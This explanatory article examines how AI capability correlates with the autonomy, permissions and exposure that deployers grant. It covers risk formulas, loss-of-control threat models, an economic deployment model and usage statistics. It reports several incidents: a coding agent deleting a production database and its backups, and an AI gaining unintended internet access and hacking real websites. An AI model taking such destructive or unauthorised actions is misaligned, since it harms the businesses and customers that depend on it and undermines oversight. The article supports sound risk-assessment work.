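# Correlation between AI capability and the autonomy and permissions deployers grant

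## What capability, permissions and exposure mean in a risk estimate

In AI risk assessment, capability means what a system can do at its best under stated conditions, such as the tools, time and help it has. Deployment exposure means how much opportunity a particular use gives the system to cause harm. The two tend to rise together because deployers usually give a more capable system longer tasks and more tools, and check less of what it does. Many risk estimates nonetheless assign each a number and multiply the two as though they were independent. How much this distorts an estimate depends on how strongly they are linked and on what the estimator included in each number.

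When a programmer asks Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, about a database in a chat window, the model returns text. The text may contain a command that would wipe the database, but someone has to run it. In April 2026 the same model was powering a coding agent (software that lets a model act through tools) at PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental firms. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, reports that the agent misinterpreted a routine task and deleted the entire production database, the live one that customers relied on, and all the backups. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours. The founder, Jer Crane, afterwards warned of "systemic failures" in the use of AI agents, as ITPro reported in *Nine seconds was all it took*.

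The same model had different permissions and autonomy in the chat window and at PocketOS. Permissions are the actions, data and tools that a deployer authorises a system to use. A chat user grants none beyond producing text. Autonomy is how far a system works without a person approving or directing its steps. Human review is the checking of an action or result before or after it takes effect. In the chat window, a person provides a form of this review because the text can reach the database only through them, but at PocketOS the nine seconds left no time for anyone to look.

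Capability hardly mattered to the final step, because deleting a database takes one short command that much weaker models could have issued. If capability played a part, it probably did so earlier, by making the model good enough for people to let it work near live systems.

Propensity is how likely a system is to attempt a harmful or unauthorised action when it has the chance. This includes actions without malice, such as a deletion that follows from a misread instruction. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the evaluation company Apollo Research, distinguishes capability, which is what a system can do under ideal conditions, from propensity, which is what it tends to do in real deployment. Some tests try to isolate propensity. *PropensityBench* (2025) gives agents tools that stand in for a dangerous capability and then sends messages that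 pressure them to finish the task, so the result reflects whether they use the tools rather than whether they have the skill.

Propensity figures transfer poorly from one setting to another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes propensity as how often and why systems use capabilities that undermine control, but a single rate measures only how often. If an agent deletes things because its instructions were ambiguous, its rate in a new deployment will depend on how ambiguous the instructions are there. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the less a deployer knows about operating conditions, the more its evaluation has to rely on capability. This is a problem for risk estimates because the propensity figure matters most in new, loosely supervised deployments.

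Exposure covers the remaining factors: how many tasks the system gets, how long they last, what it may access during them, and how little anyone checks its work. Estimators often average exposure over a deployment class, which is a group of uses with similar permissions, review and stakes, such as unattended coding agents. High exposure does not require high capability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of failure modes, notes that a system of fairly limited ability can have major consequences if it is widely deployed or has a critical operational role.

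### The simplest risk product and its units

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names three conditions for losing control of AI systems. The systems must have sufficient capabilities, they must have a propensity to use them harmfully, and people must deploy them where they have, or can gain, the access and opportunity to do harm. All of these have to hold at once, which is the case for multiplying: if any factor is zero, so is the risk. For a smaller harm such as a deleted database, the simplest risk product is:

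expected harmful events per year = attempts per task × successes per attempt × tasks per year

Propensity is the number of attempts per task. The number of successes per attempt depends on the agent's capability and on any obstacles, such as a backup that the agent cannot reach. Exposure, in its simplest form, is the number of tasks per year. When these three rates are multiplied, the tasks and attempts cancel, leaving events per year. Multiplying that by the average loss per event gives the expected yearly loss.

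In an invented example, a company runs 10,000 agent tasks a year with access to production systems, one task in 10,000 includes a destructive attempt, and one attempt in five succeeds. Multiplying these gives 0.2 events a year, or one every five years on average. This is an expected count, not a probability, though the two are close for small values. If the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one event in the year is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18 per cent. An expected count can exceed one, and a count of 3.2 corresponds to a probability of about 96 per cent.

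Exposure can instead enter as a probability, such as a 0.3 chance that a randomly chosen task runs with production access. Multiplying that by the same propensity and success rate gives a 0.000006 chance of an event per task. Over a year of 10,000 such tasks, the expected number of events is 0.06, so reading the per-task figure as an annual chance understates the risk by a factor of about ten thousand. A probability also can't exceed one. If exposure is scored from 0 to 1 according to access, and every unattended task at a company already has full access, the score stays the same when the company goes from a thousand of those tasks a day to a hundred thousand.

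Hours at risk are a third possible unit, and here the mistake is easier to miss. If the 10,000 tasks take half an hour each, they total 5,000 hours, so one attempt per 10,000 tasks is the same as one per 5,000 hours, and either unit gives 0.2 events. Suppose the company then buys a better model and gives it 10,000 eight-hour tasks. Carrying over the rate per task gives 0.2 events again, but carrying over the rate per hour gives 16 attempts in 80,000 hours, and so 3.2 events.

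The choice between a per-task and an hourly failure rate depends on whether chances to go wrong come once per task or throughout it. For long agent runs, where one action follows another for hours, the hourly rate seems the better guess, though it shouldn't be expected to hold exactly. Longer tasks are one of the main ways more capable models gain exposure, and a per-task rate measured on short tasks leaves out that growth.

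### Autonomy is a design choice

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers define and test agents, describes autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The second definition is more useful for a risk estimate, because a capacity that nobody enables adds nothing to exposure.

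Feng and colleagues make their case with an example in which only the user's role changes. The agent keeps the same model, tools (screen navigation, web browsing, code execution and document writing) and computer, and the request is always to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

A user acting as an operator plans the work and opens the browser, while the agent offers search terms or summaries. A collaborator drafts the plan and divides the tasks with the agent, and can take over the agent's share at any time. A consultant comments on the agent's plan and sources but may have no way to take over directly. An approver hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve, such as a login screen, or needs sign-off on something consequential. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off switch.

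Commercial products now offer a similar choice in a menu. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes the options in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In manual mode, the agent stops for the user's approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second model reviews the actions instead. Another mode runs all tools without permission prompts. Users can switch modes with a keyboard shortcut, and the underlying model stays the same. The default mode also matters, and Anthropic has set it to auto on several subscription plans.

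An agent's autonomy is also distinct from what its tools let it do. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs all day in the background without supervision but can only call a calculator. It has high autonomy but can do very little. Another agent may have many tools but ask its user before using them. Reversibility is separate from both the approval rule and the tool list. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) observes that the autonomy design determines whether a person must approve an action, while whether anyone can undo it depends on the action itself. A change to a code repository is usually easy to roll back, but deleting a database along with its backups is not.

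Feng and colleagues suggest measuring autonomy by running an agent on test tasks with no user involvement, then adding involvement round by round until the agent passes a set threshold. An agent that passes every task alone gets the top level. But a more capable agent will pass with less help, so the score partly measures capability again, which fits poorly with the rest of their proposal. To find out how much autonomy a deployment has, an estimator would do better to look at its settings and logs.

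A company can treat capability and autonomy as separate decisions and still end up with a correlation between them. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework written at the oil company ExxonMobil, compares agents to employees, who may be fully able to do a job and still need approval before doing it. Under the framework, a deployer rates an agent on five levels of capability and then chooses among five levels of autonomy. Capability limits that choice, so an agent at the lowest capability level can get only the lowest level of autonomy, while an agent at the highest can get any of the five. If deployers picked evenly among the levels open to them, average autonomy would rise from 1 to 3 as capability rose from 1 to 5, even if no one had decided to give more capable agents more autonomy. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay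 within the lower three levels of autonomy, which would weaken the correlation among the most capable agents.

### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

Autonomy concerns who approves the steps. Stix and colleagues use three terms to describe what the system can reach and what is at stake. The deployment context is the combination of a use case and an environment. An army might use one model to transliterate archival documents and another in its targeting system. The two share an environment, but only the targeting system is a high-stakes context. Affordances are the resources and opportunities that the environment gives the system to affect the world, such as an internet connection, a mail server or the means to open cloud accounts. Permissions are the authorisations to use these affordances.

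A system can't post to a social media site if it can load the site and read the posts but has no permission to publish, or if it has permission to publish but no connection to the site. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes nearly the same division, using the terms criticality, access and permissions.

Most estimates can use "permissions" to cover both access and authorisation, since the deployer grants both. But in an accident, an agent can have access without authorisation, for example when it finds a working password that nobody meant it to use. An estimate based on the written policy would miss that exposure.

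Stix and colleagues call capability and propensity "intrinsic" factors and their own three factors "extrinsic". They advise policymakers to work on the extrinsic factors for now, because researchers do not agree on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control or at what threshold. This is reasonable advice about where to intervene, but it does not mean that the two groups of factors vary separately. Stix and colleagues expect them to be linked, arguing that economic gain will bring AI systems more affordances and permissions over time, in part because of the systems' increased abilities.

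They also note that affordances partly determine how close a system comes to its capability ceiling. A research agent with web access usually scores higher than the same agent without it. Many capability figures therefore include the effect of tool access before anyone estimates exposure.

### Independence, conditional probability and correlation

Two facts are independent when learning one doesn't change the chance of the other. The chance of both is then the product of their separate chances. A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given another, such as the chance that a deployment has production access given that it uses a more capable model. The table below describes 100 imaginary deployments, half with a weaker model and half with a more capable one. Across both rows, 40 of the 100 have production access.

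| Deployments with production access | Weaker model (50) | More capable model (50) | All (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access independent of capability | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Access linked to capability | 10 | 30 | 40 |

Where access is independent of the model, its chance is 40 per cent whichever model is running. Half the deployments have the more capable model, so 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, or 20 of the 100, combine that model with access. Where access is linked to the model, the same multiplication still gives 20, but the true number is 30. Using the conditional chance corrects the error, because 60 per cent of the deployments with the more capable model have access, and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The chance of A and B is always the chance of A times the chance of B *given A*, whether or not A and B are independent. In a risk product, that means multiplying the chance of access by the chance of an attempt given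 access, and then by the chance of success given both.

Correlation expresses the link as a number between −1 and 1. It is zero in the independent row and about 0.41 in the linked one. It doesn't identify the cause. Deployers may grant access because the model is good, or software companies may be quicker than others both to buy new models and to connect agents to their servers. Multiplying the overall figures gives the wrong answer in either case. The correlation would be negative if companies restricted their strongest models and gave weaker ones more freedom.

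Risk analysts argued about this well before AI agents. In 2010 a National Research Council committee examined the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence in its *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis*. The committee found that the formula works well for floods, where threat is the yearly frequency of a given river flow, vulnerability is the chance that the levee fails under that load, and consequence is the damage behind the levee. It judged the formula inadequate for calculating terrorism risk, because the factors are typically not independent and because choices that affect one factor influence the others. Analysts can in principle account for the dependence by multiplying conditional probabilities, but the committee saw no similarly simple way to represent these feedbacks. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability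 × Consequence”*, had already criticised the formula as a basis for setting priorities. Correlations that the formula leaves out can even reverse its ranking of targets.

The committee listed a feedback in flood risk among the deeper uncertainties. Better protection encourages people to build on the flood plain, so the damage is greater when the levee does fail. AI deployment may work in a similar way, with deployers letting a model work on more valuable systems when it makes fewer mistakes.

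Undercounting means underestimating risk by ignoring that more capable systems also have more exposure, as when someone multiplies average capability by average exposure. Double counting means letting the same influence enter two factors of one product. Suppose a tester measures an agent's success rate with full access to a company's servers. If an estimator multiplies that rate by an exposure score that is high because of the same access, the access raises the result twice. Double counting can also make a risk look too small, if the estimator credits the same human reviewer once with stopping attempts and again with reducing exposure.

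## Why deployers give more capable systems more room, and sometimes less

A deployer deciding how closely to watch an agent weighs the effort of checking its work against the harm from the mistakes a check would catch. In a hypothetical case, a check takes an employee ten minutes, and a missed mistake takes 200 minutes longer to fix than one caught immediately. If the agent gets one task in ten wrong, skipping the check adds an average of 20 minutes of work per task, so the employee keeps checking. If a better model gets only three tasks in a hundred wrong, skipping the check adds an average of six minutes, so a ten-minute check is no longer worthwhile.

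The better model makes fewer mistakes, but now nobody catches them. If the checks used to catch everything, the firm once lost no time to unnoticed mistakes and now loses six minutes per task. It still saves time overall, because the change saves ten minutes per task before that loss. But a risk estimate that used the new failure rate and assumed the old level of review would miss the loss.

Higher stakes make checking more worthwhile. If a mistake that slipped through wasted an extra 1,000 minutes, the employee would lose 30 minutes per task on average by skipping the check, even with the better model, and so would keep checking. Greater capability therefore reduces review as long as the stakes stay roughly constant, but they may rise because people tend to give better models more valuable work.

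### Reliable systems and long tasks

Anthropic described this incentive in its system card (the safety and capability report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026. In a passage reproduced in *Excerpts and Notes on Mythos Model Card*, the company writes that people can productively give more capable models greater autonomy and more powerful affordances, which creates "a natural incentive for users to oversee them less closely". It adds that such models often use complex tools in ways the average user finds less intuitive, which makes casual oversight harder. Checking therefore takes longer. If the check in the example took 25 minutes, the employee would drop it even for the agent that fails one task in ten.

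According to the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic's staff had seen unprecedented reliability and alignment in the model, so they used it for many purposes, gave it more affordances than its predecessors and checked in on it less. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) says Mythos Preview appears to be the company's best-aligned release so far, yet rates the risk from its autonomous actions as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

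The system card explains how both can be true with an analogy that the Institute for Security and Technology quotes in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. A seasoned mountaineering guide can put clients in greater danger than a careless novice, because clients hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs and follow the guide to more remote places. The evidence is one company's account of its own staff, who know the model unusually well, so ordinary deployers may behave differently. But Anthropic supervised the model less as it improved, even though it had strong reasons to be careful.

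On long tasks, approving each step becomes impractical however much the deployer trusts the system. The risk update describes Mythos Preview as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours or days. An agent that asked for approval every five minutes during an eight-hour run would interrupt its user 96 times, and would have to wait whenever the user was away. Much of the benefit of a long run is that nobody has to be there, so the deployer must accept fewer approvals or stick to shorter tasks. Deployers of weaker models rarely face that choice, because those models fail well before the eight hours are up.

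### Trust, familiarity and fatigue

Users also loosen permissions for reasons that have less to do with the system's capability. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 about how they handle an agent's permission requests. They then used the recurring answers to design a survey of 115 practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions on permissions and oversight.

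| What practitioners reported | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| More willing to grant read-only access | 98.1% |
| More willing in a controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |
| More willing when they trust the tool or vendor | 57.0% |
| Less careful about requests than they used to be | 33.6% |
| Less watchful once the agent has proved reliable | 31.8% |
| Approve requests by default | 20.6% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
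| Less willing to let the agent delete files | 69.2% |
| Would never grant access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Would never grant root access (full control of the machine) | 56.1% |

Two interviewees said they paid less attention after an agent had performed well several times, but others did so because they were tired or in a hurry. One complained that an agent saves little time if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after a run of similar requests. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against reading repeated approvals as growing trust, because the approvals may come from habit or delivery pressure.

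The difference between trust and habit matters for a risk estimate because habit can raise exposure while capability stays the same. Someone who has used one model for a year may watch it less closely than at the start. Vendors release better models over the same year, so data that track capability and autonomy by date would show both rising even if familiarity caused the whole increase in autonomy. Fatigue is more closely connected to capability, because agents that can work for longer also generate more requests.

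Fewer approvals don't always mean more exposure to harm. Several interviewees paid less attention to approval requests when the agent was running in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the machine. A user who sets up a sandbox and then stops reading them has replaced one safeguard with another, but the log would show only that the agent had more autonomy.

The survey can't show whether people who use stronger models grant them more autonomy and permissions. Salerno and colleagues kept the questionnaire short and didn't record enough background to compare respondents by tool. The respondents were also volunteers describing their own habits, and people may well overstate how careful they are.

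### What makes users more cautious

The refusals in the survey suggest that the link is weaker for some permissions than for others. More than half of the respondents would never grant root access, and more than half would never grant access to sensitive data. If they keep to that, they may give a better model longer tasks and less supervision, but not the permissions that could do the most damage. Only 23.4 per cent rule out deletion altogether. Many of the rest decide case by case, and 67.3 per cent are less likely to approve a request that doesn't fit the task.

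An assistant's mistakes also make people less willing to grant it access. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. In each of 20 questions, the assistant requested data to carry out a task, such as booking travel. Participants could allow or refuse access to each item, either just this time or permanently. In five of the questions, the assistant also requested data it didn't need.

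In the questions without a mistake, 17.2 per cent of participants never chose "always share", compared with 25.6 per cent in the questions where the assistant had asked for unnecessary data. Some of this increase may come from the design, because there were only five questions with a mistake and fifteen without, so participants had fewer chances to choose any given answer. The share who chose "never share", a permanent refusal, at least once also rose, from 68.0 per cent in the questions without a mistake to 78.8 per cent in those with one. Having fewer questions can't explain that rise. Among participants who granted standing permissions, the mistakes made no substantial difference to how they used them.

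The study varied the assistant's mistakes, not the model behind it. Still, if visible mistakes make some users withhold standing permissions, a model that makes fewer such mistakes should keep more permissions. But users have to notice the mistakes. When participants wrongly believed an item was necessary, they agreed to share it about 78 per cent of the time. A capable agent whose methods are hard to follow could therefore make mistakes without losing any trust.

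Wu and colleagues also found that people who knew AI better and used it more were more willing to share data, which fits the practitioners' accounts of growing less careful. The stakes had a large effect here too, with participants choosing "always share" for 55.6 per cent of items in entertainment but only 22.2 per cent in finance. Participants were responding to hypothetical requests to share data, not deciding whether to let an agent act, so the percentages themselves are weak evidence of how people configure a coding agent.

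### Capability as a ceiling, risk as the limit below it

An organisation can make this caution a rule instead of leaving it to each user. In ExxonMobil's framework, an agent's capability sets the maximum autonomy it can have, and reviewers use a risk assessment to decide how much of that it gets. If the risk at one level is unacceptable, they consider a lower one. At the lowest level, a person does the work and calls the agent for individual tasks. If even that is too risky, Zheng and colleagues advise redesigning the application before deploying it.

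They describe two systems that the company gives less autonomy than their capabilities would allow. One finds and repairs gaps in sensor data from drilling. It can pursue a goal through several steps by itself, which is the fourth of the five capability levels, but the company allows it only the third level of autonomy, where a supervisor approves consequential actions. A badly chosen repair could corrupt other data that depend on the repaired data. The company lets the system act at all because staff can check its results against known values and reverse its repairs.

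The other system helps engineers work through about 20,000 field reports a year. It is at the third level of capability and the second level of autonomy, where it gives advice and people do everything else. Zheng and colleagues say the limit is tighter because nobody can check the system's conclusions against an independent record, interpreting the reports takes engineering judgement, and a sizing mistake can't be undone once the equipment is down the well.

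Both systems sit one level below their ceilings, so the more capable one still has more autonomy. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they show how such a rule can reduce every system's autonomy and still leave autonomy correlated with capability. The correlation would disappear only if the risk assessment lowered the most capable systems' autonomy by more than the others'. That could happen if deployers gave the most capable systems the riskiest work, but here the less capable system had the riskier job.

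Under the framework, autonomy can also change while capability stays fixed. Zheng and colleagues say an organisation could start the data-repair system as an adviser, improve the means of undoing errors, and then let the system act, without reassessing its capability. The organisation could also return the system to advising if conditions got worse.

### Models withheld from the public but not from staff

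Developers can also take the more drastic step of withholding a model from general release. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic says it decided against general availability because of the model's large increase in capabilities. It instead offered the model to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Mythos Preview was therefore less available to outside users than Claude Opus 4.6, its weaker predecessor.

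Inside Anthropic, by contrast, the risk update reports heavy use of Mythos Preview for coding, data generation and other agentic work, some of it without frequent human interaction. The company withheld one important permission, the ability to manage access controls. But it acknowledges that the model had the opportunity to perform most of the harmful actions under assessment, and that limited affordances alone couldn't rule out any of the routes to harm. For harms that start inside the company, an estimate based on public availability would therefore get the sign of the correlation between capability and permissions wrong.

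In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an even stronger model, called Model 2. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the company had no plans to release it but was using it "heavily" for coding, agentic work and data generation. Safety may not have been the reason, since Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of these. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the disclosure, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), considers several explanations, including that the model is specialised for internal tasks and that it is too dangerous to release.

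An AI system used internally can also have more access than anyone decided to grant. Mowshowitz describes an evaluation in which Anthropic's AI had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company noticed only during a large retrospective review.

OpenAI also paused parts of its work on Astra in August 2026 over concerns about the model's cyber capabilities. This may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically for that reason, according to Axios in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). By early September OpenAI had introduced GPT-6 Astra, at first for a limited set of organisations, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety Overview GPT-6 Astra* also lists tighter rules for its own staff: stricter isolation, monitoring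 of everything the model does, including its written reasoning, and an alignment evaluation that can block internal use.

Mythos Preview and the August pause are better examples than Model 2 of greater capability leading to less exposure, though the restriction on Mythos Preview applied only to outsiders. Model 2 isn't clearly an example.

A developer can also restrict a model in some subjects and not others. Fable 5 scores about as well as Anthropic's more capable Mythos 5 except in subjects where its safety classifiers, which detect risky content, apply. In those subjects, it scores about as well as the older Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic. An estimate of harm in a restricted subject should use the lower score.

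### Choi's model of how widely a firm deploys AI

A firm that buys access to a model has to decide how widely to use it. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, treats this as a choice of two quantities, the scope of deployment (α) and spending on security (d). The firm's profit is:

profit = (θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)]λαθ − d

Each unit of scope earns an amount determined by the AI's capability, θ, and the firm's readiness to use AI, μ, which may be higher, for instance, because the firm has reorganised its workflows. α²/2 is the cost of fitting AI into the organisation, which grows faster than scope does. The third term is the expected loss from a security breach. The chance of a breach, α/(α + d), rises with scope and falls with spending. The damage is λαθ, where λ is larger for firms that are worse at containing breaches. The damage depends on capability because Choi assumes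 that firms give more capable systems more authority, meaning access to data, connections to other systems and the right to act.

The first step in finding the most profitable scope is to find the best level of security spending, d, for a fixed α. One more unit of spending costs 1 and cuts the expected loss by λθα²/(α + d)². Setting these equal gives α + d = α√(λθ), so d = α(√(λθ) − 1). This is positive only when λθ is above 1. Otherwise the firm does best to spend nothing.

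With that spending, the chance of a breach is 1/√(λθ) and the expected loss is α√(λθ). Adding the spending itself, security costs the firm 2√(λθ) − 1 for each unit of scope. Profit becomes:

profit = (θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ))α − α²/2

The derivative with respect to α is zero at the optimal scope:

α* = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

A small increase in capability, θ, raises the optimal scope at a rate of 1 through productivity and lowers it at a rate of √(λ/θ) through security costs. While θ is below λ, the second effect is larger, so the firm should deploy a better model less widely. Choi calls this the deployment paradox. Once θ passes λ, the optimal scope rises again. The paradox doesn't occur if λ is 1 or less.

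Lower scope doesn't necessarily mean lower exposure. The example below is invented, not Choi's, and uses λ = 4 and μ = 6. Authority equals θ, so αθ is scope times authority.

| Capability θ | Scope α* | Scope × authority αθ | Security spending d | Chance of a breach | Damage if breached | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1/2 | 16 | 8 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 9 | 1/4 | 48 | 12 |
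| 9 | 4 | 36 | 20 | 1/6 | 144 | 24 |

When capability rises from 1 to 4, the firm cuts its scope by a quarter but gives each deployment four times the authority, so scope times authority triples. Someone who counted only deployments would wrongly conclude that the firm had become more cautious. At a capability of 9, scope is back at its original level, and scope times authority is nine times its original value. The expected loss only triples, because extra security spending absorbs part of the increase.

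The firm's profit at the optimum is α*²/2, or 8, 4.5 and 8 in the three rows. A firm using the weakest model would therefore reject the middle one and be indifferent between keeping its current model and switching to the strongest. Choi uses the term "sandboxing trap" for cases where a firm keeps an old system because its controls make the better one less profitable. The trap limits exposure by affecting which model the firm chooses. Choi notes in a footnote that competition may weaken this effect, since a firm whose rivals have adopted the stronger model may feel forced to follow.

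For a firm that does upgrade, total exposure (αθ, or scope times authority) falls only in unusual conditions. As long as λθ is above 1, differentiating αθ shows that it can fall with capability only if μ + 1 is less than 1.125λ. Choi's model already requires μ + 1 to exceed λ, because otherwise the firm would stop using AI altogether at some capability level. That leaves a narrow band of firms for which AI is barely worth having. Choi's illustration for healthcare, which has the costliest breaches of the four industries considered, lies outside that band. As capability rises from 0.5 to 2, healthcare's optimal scope drops from 1.50 to 1.00, while total exposure rises from 0.75 to 2.

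Better containment can increase the expected loss too. Suppose the firm in the middle row of the table improves its controls enough to cut λ from 4 to 1. Its best scope then rises from 3 to 7. Security spending falls from 9 to 7, the chance of a breach rises from a quarter to a half, and the expected loss rises from 12 to 14, even though each unit of exposure would do only a quarter as much damage as before. The National Research Council committee saw the same feedback on flood plains, where better protection encourages people to build.

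Firms also leave out losses that fall on others, such as customers whose data leak. Choi adds these by multiplying λ by 1 + e, where e is the outside loss as a fraction of the firm's own. If e is 0.5, the best scope in the middle row is about 1.2 for society as a whole, compared with 3 for the firm. The model therefore predicts that a profit-seeking firm will be less cautious than the full losses would justify.

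### How fast authority grows with capability

In Choi's baseline model, authority is proportional to capability. The general form is a(θ) = θ^γ, where θ is capability, a is authority and γ is the elasticity of authority, so a 1 per cent rise in capability raises authority by about γ per cent. Exposure elasticity is the percentage change in exposure that accompanies a 1 per cent rise in capability. It is broader than γ because it also includes the change in scope, while γ covers only the authority of each deployed unit.

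Putting θ^γ into the damage term in place of θ gives α* = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ^γ), provided that λθ^γ is above 1. With the same invented values of λ and μ, the results are:

| γ | Scope at θ = 1, 4, 9 | Scope × authority at θ = 1, 4, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 7, 12 | 4, 7, 12 |
| 0.5 | 4, 5.3, 9.1 | 4, 10.7, 27.2 |
| 1 | 4, 3, 4 | 4, 12, 36 |

When γ is 0, the firm gives a more capable system no more authority than a weaker one, and the deployment paradox disappears. Total exposure still triples as capability rises from 1 to 9, because a better model that is no more dangerous to deploy is worth using more widely. Cutting γ from 1 to 0.5 makes little difference to total exposure. Its average elasticity over that range is 1 when γ is 1, about 0.87 when γ is 0.5, and 0.5 when γ is 0. A researcher who measured only each agent's permissions would find no link with capability when γ is 0.

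Choi's model probably overstates the downward force. Its losses come from breaches, whose probability depends on scope and security spending but not on the system's own mistakes. Greater reliability therefore doesn't reduce losses in the model, although it is one of the main reasons deployers loosen control. Choi also assumes that the firm knows its expected losses and adjusts its security spending to match, but practitioners who approve requests by default because they are tired aren't making that calculation.

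Choi assumes that authority rises with capability only in firms whose access controls have lagged behind the models they use, and calls the assumption "a scope condition, not an empirical regularity". A firm that gives each system only the access its task requires could have a γ near zero. Choi cites a 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74 per cent of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary, but points out that such surveys don't directly show whether authority varies with capability. According to Choi, no existing dataset records how AI systems' operational authority varies with their capability.

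## What usage data show about the link

Choi found no dataset that lists each system's capability beside the authority its deployer gave it. AI companies' logs contain much of the data needed to build one, and some companies have published summaries. These summaries cover how long agents run, how often people approve or interrupt them, and which tools they use, but they rarely compare users of different models.

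### How long agents run

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which studied Claude Code and requests that customers' own software sent to Anthropic's models. The study timed each Claude Code turn from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same.

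The longest turns add little to the total running time. If every turn in the top thousandth lasted 25 minutes, they would add 1.5 seconds to the average turn, and if each lasted 45 minutes, they would add 2.7 seconds. The real contribution is larger because some turns run longer, but growth in the number of users probably matters much more. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, which would roughly double the total running time if the new users worked as much as the old ones. The number of turns is therefore the best starting point for estimating the risk of a harm that any single command could cause. The longest turns matter more for harms that require hours without supervision.

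Turn length also doesn't show how many agents are working at once. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10 per cent of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran at least three Codex agents at once at some point each week. Inside OpenAI, the median researcher generated more than 50 times as much output a month from Codex and ChatGPT in June 2026 as in November 2025. By June, the heaviest 1 per cent of the company's daily users regularly used more than 60 hours of agent work in a day, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026). That requires at least three agents running at once for part of the day, even if no single turn is long.

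Running time is a poor measure of task size because a faster model finishes the same work sooner, so OpenAI had a language model estimate how long each Codex request would have taken a person. In May 2026, 70.2 per cent of sampled individual users made at least one request worth more than an hour of human work, and 25.6 per cent made one worth more than eight hours. Johnston and colleagues found that the eight-hour share had grown nearly tenfold since the start of the year. OpenAI calls the thresholds directional rather than exact, and the figures come from a sample of 0.1 per cent of users.

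Tasks did not necessarily become ten times as long. When few users are above the eight-hour threshold, a modest increase in task length can multiply their number. In May, by contrast, making every user's longest request eight times as long would have raised the share above eight hours to 70.2 per cent, less than three times the actual figure. People who send more requests are also more likely to send at least one large one, even if their typical request stays the same.

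The middle of the distribution has moved much less than the top. Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from between October 2025 and April 2026, and estimated the value of tasks by comparing them with freelance job postings. The value of the typical task rose by about 25 per cent over the seven months.

### Approvals and interruptions

In the February study, Anthropic also tracked how often users let Claude Code run without approving its actions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used this full auto-approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent.

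These data link autonomy to users' experience, and only indirectly to model capability. They cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so people who reached 750 sessions had probably also moved to a newer model. Those people may also have trusted the agent more from the start, because people who distrust an agent are unlikely to use it 750 times. And Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the rise in autonomy came from people finding the setting they wanted.

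Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong, instead of approving each step. They may also be giving the agent harder tasks, which would need more correction. Treating every auto-approved session as unsupervised would overstate the exposure, but an interruption helps only if there is time for one, and at PocketOS there were nine seconds to intervene.

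Anthropic used a Claude model to judge whether a person was involved each time an agent used a tool in customers' own software. It found some human involvement in 87 per cent of tool uses on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67 per cent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds because the model sometimes detected a person where there was none. However, they could also miss reviews that happen later in a customer's own system, which Anthropic can't see.

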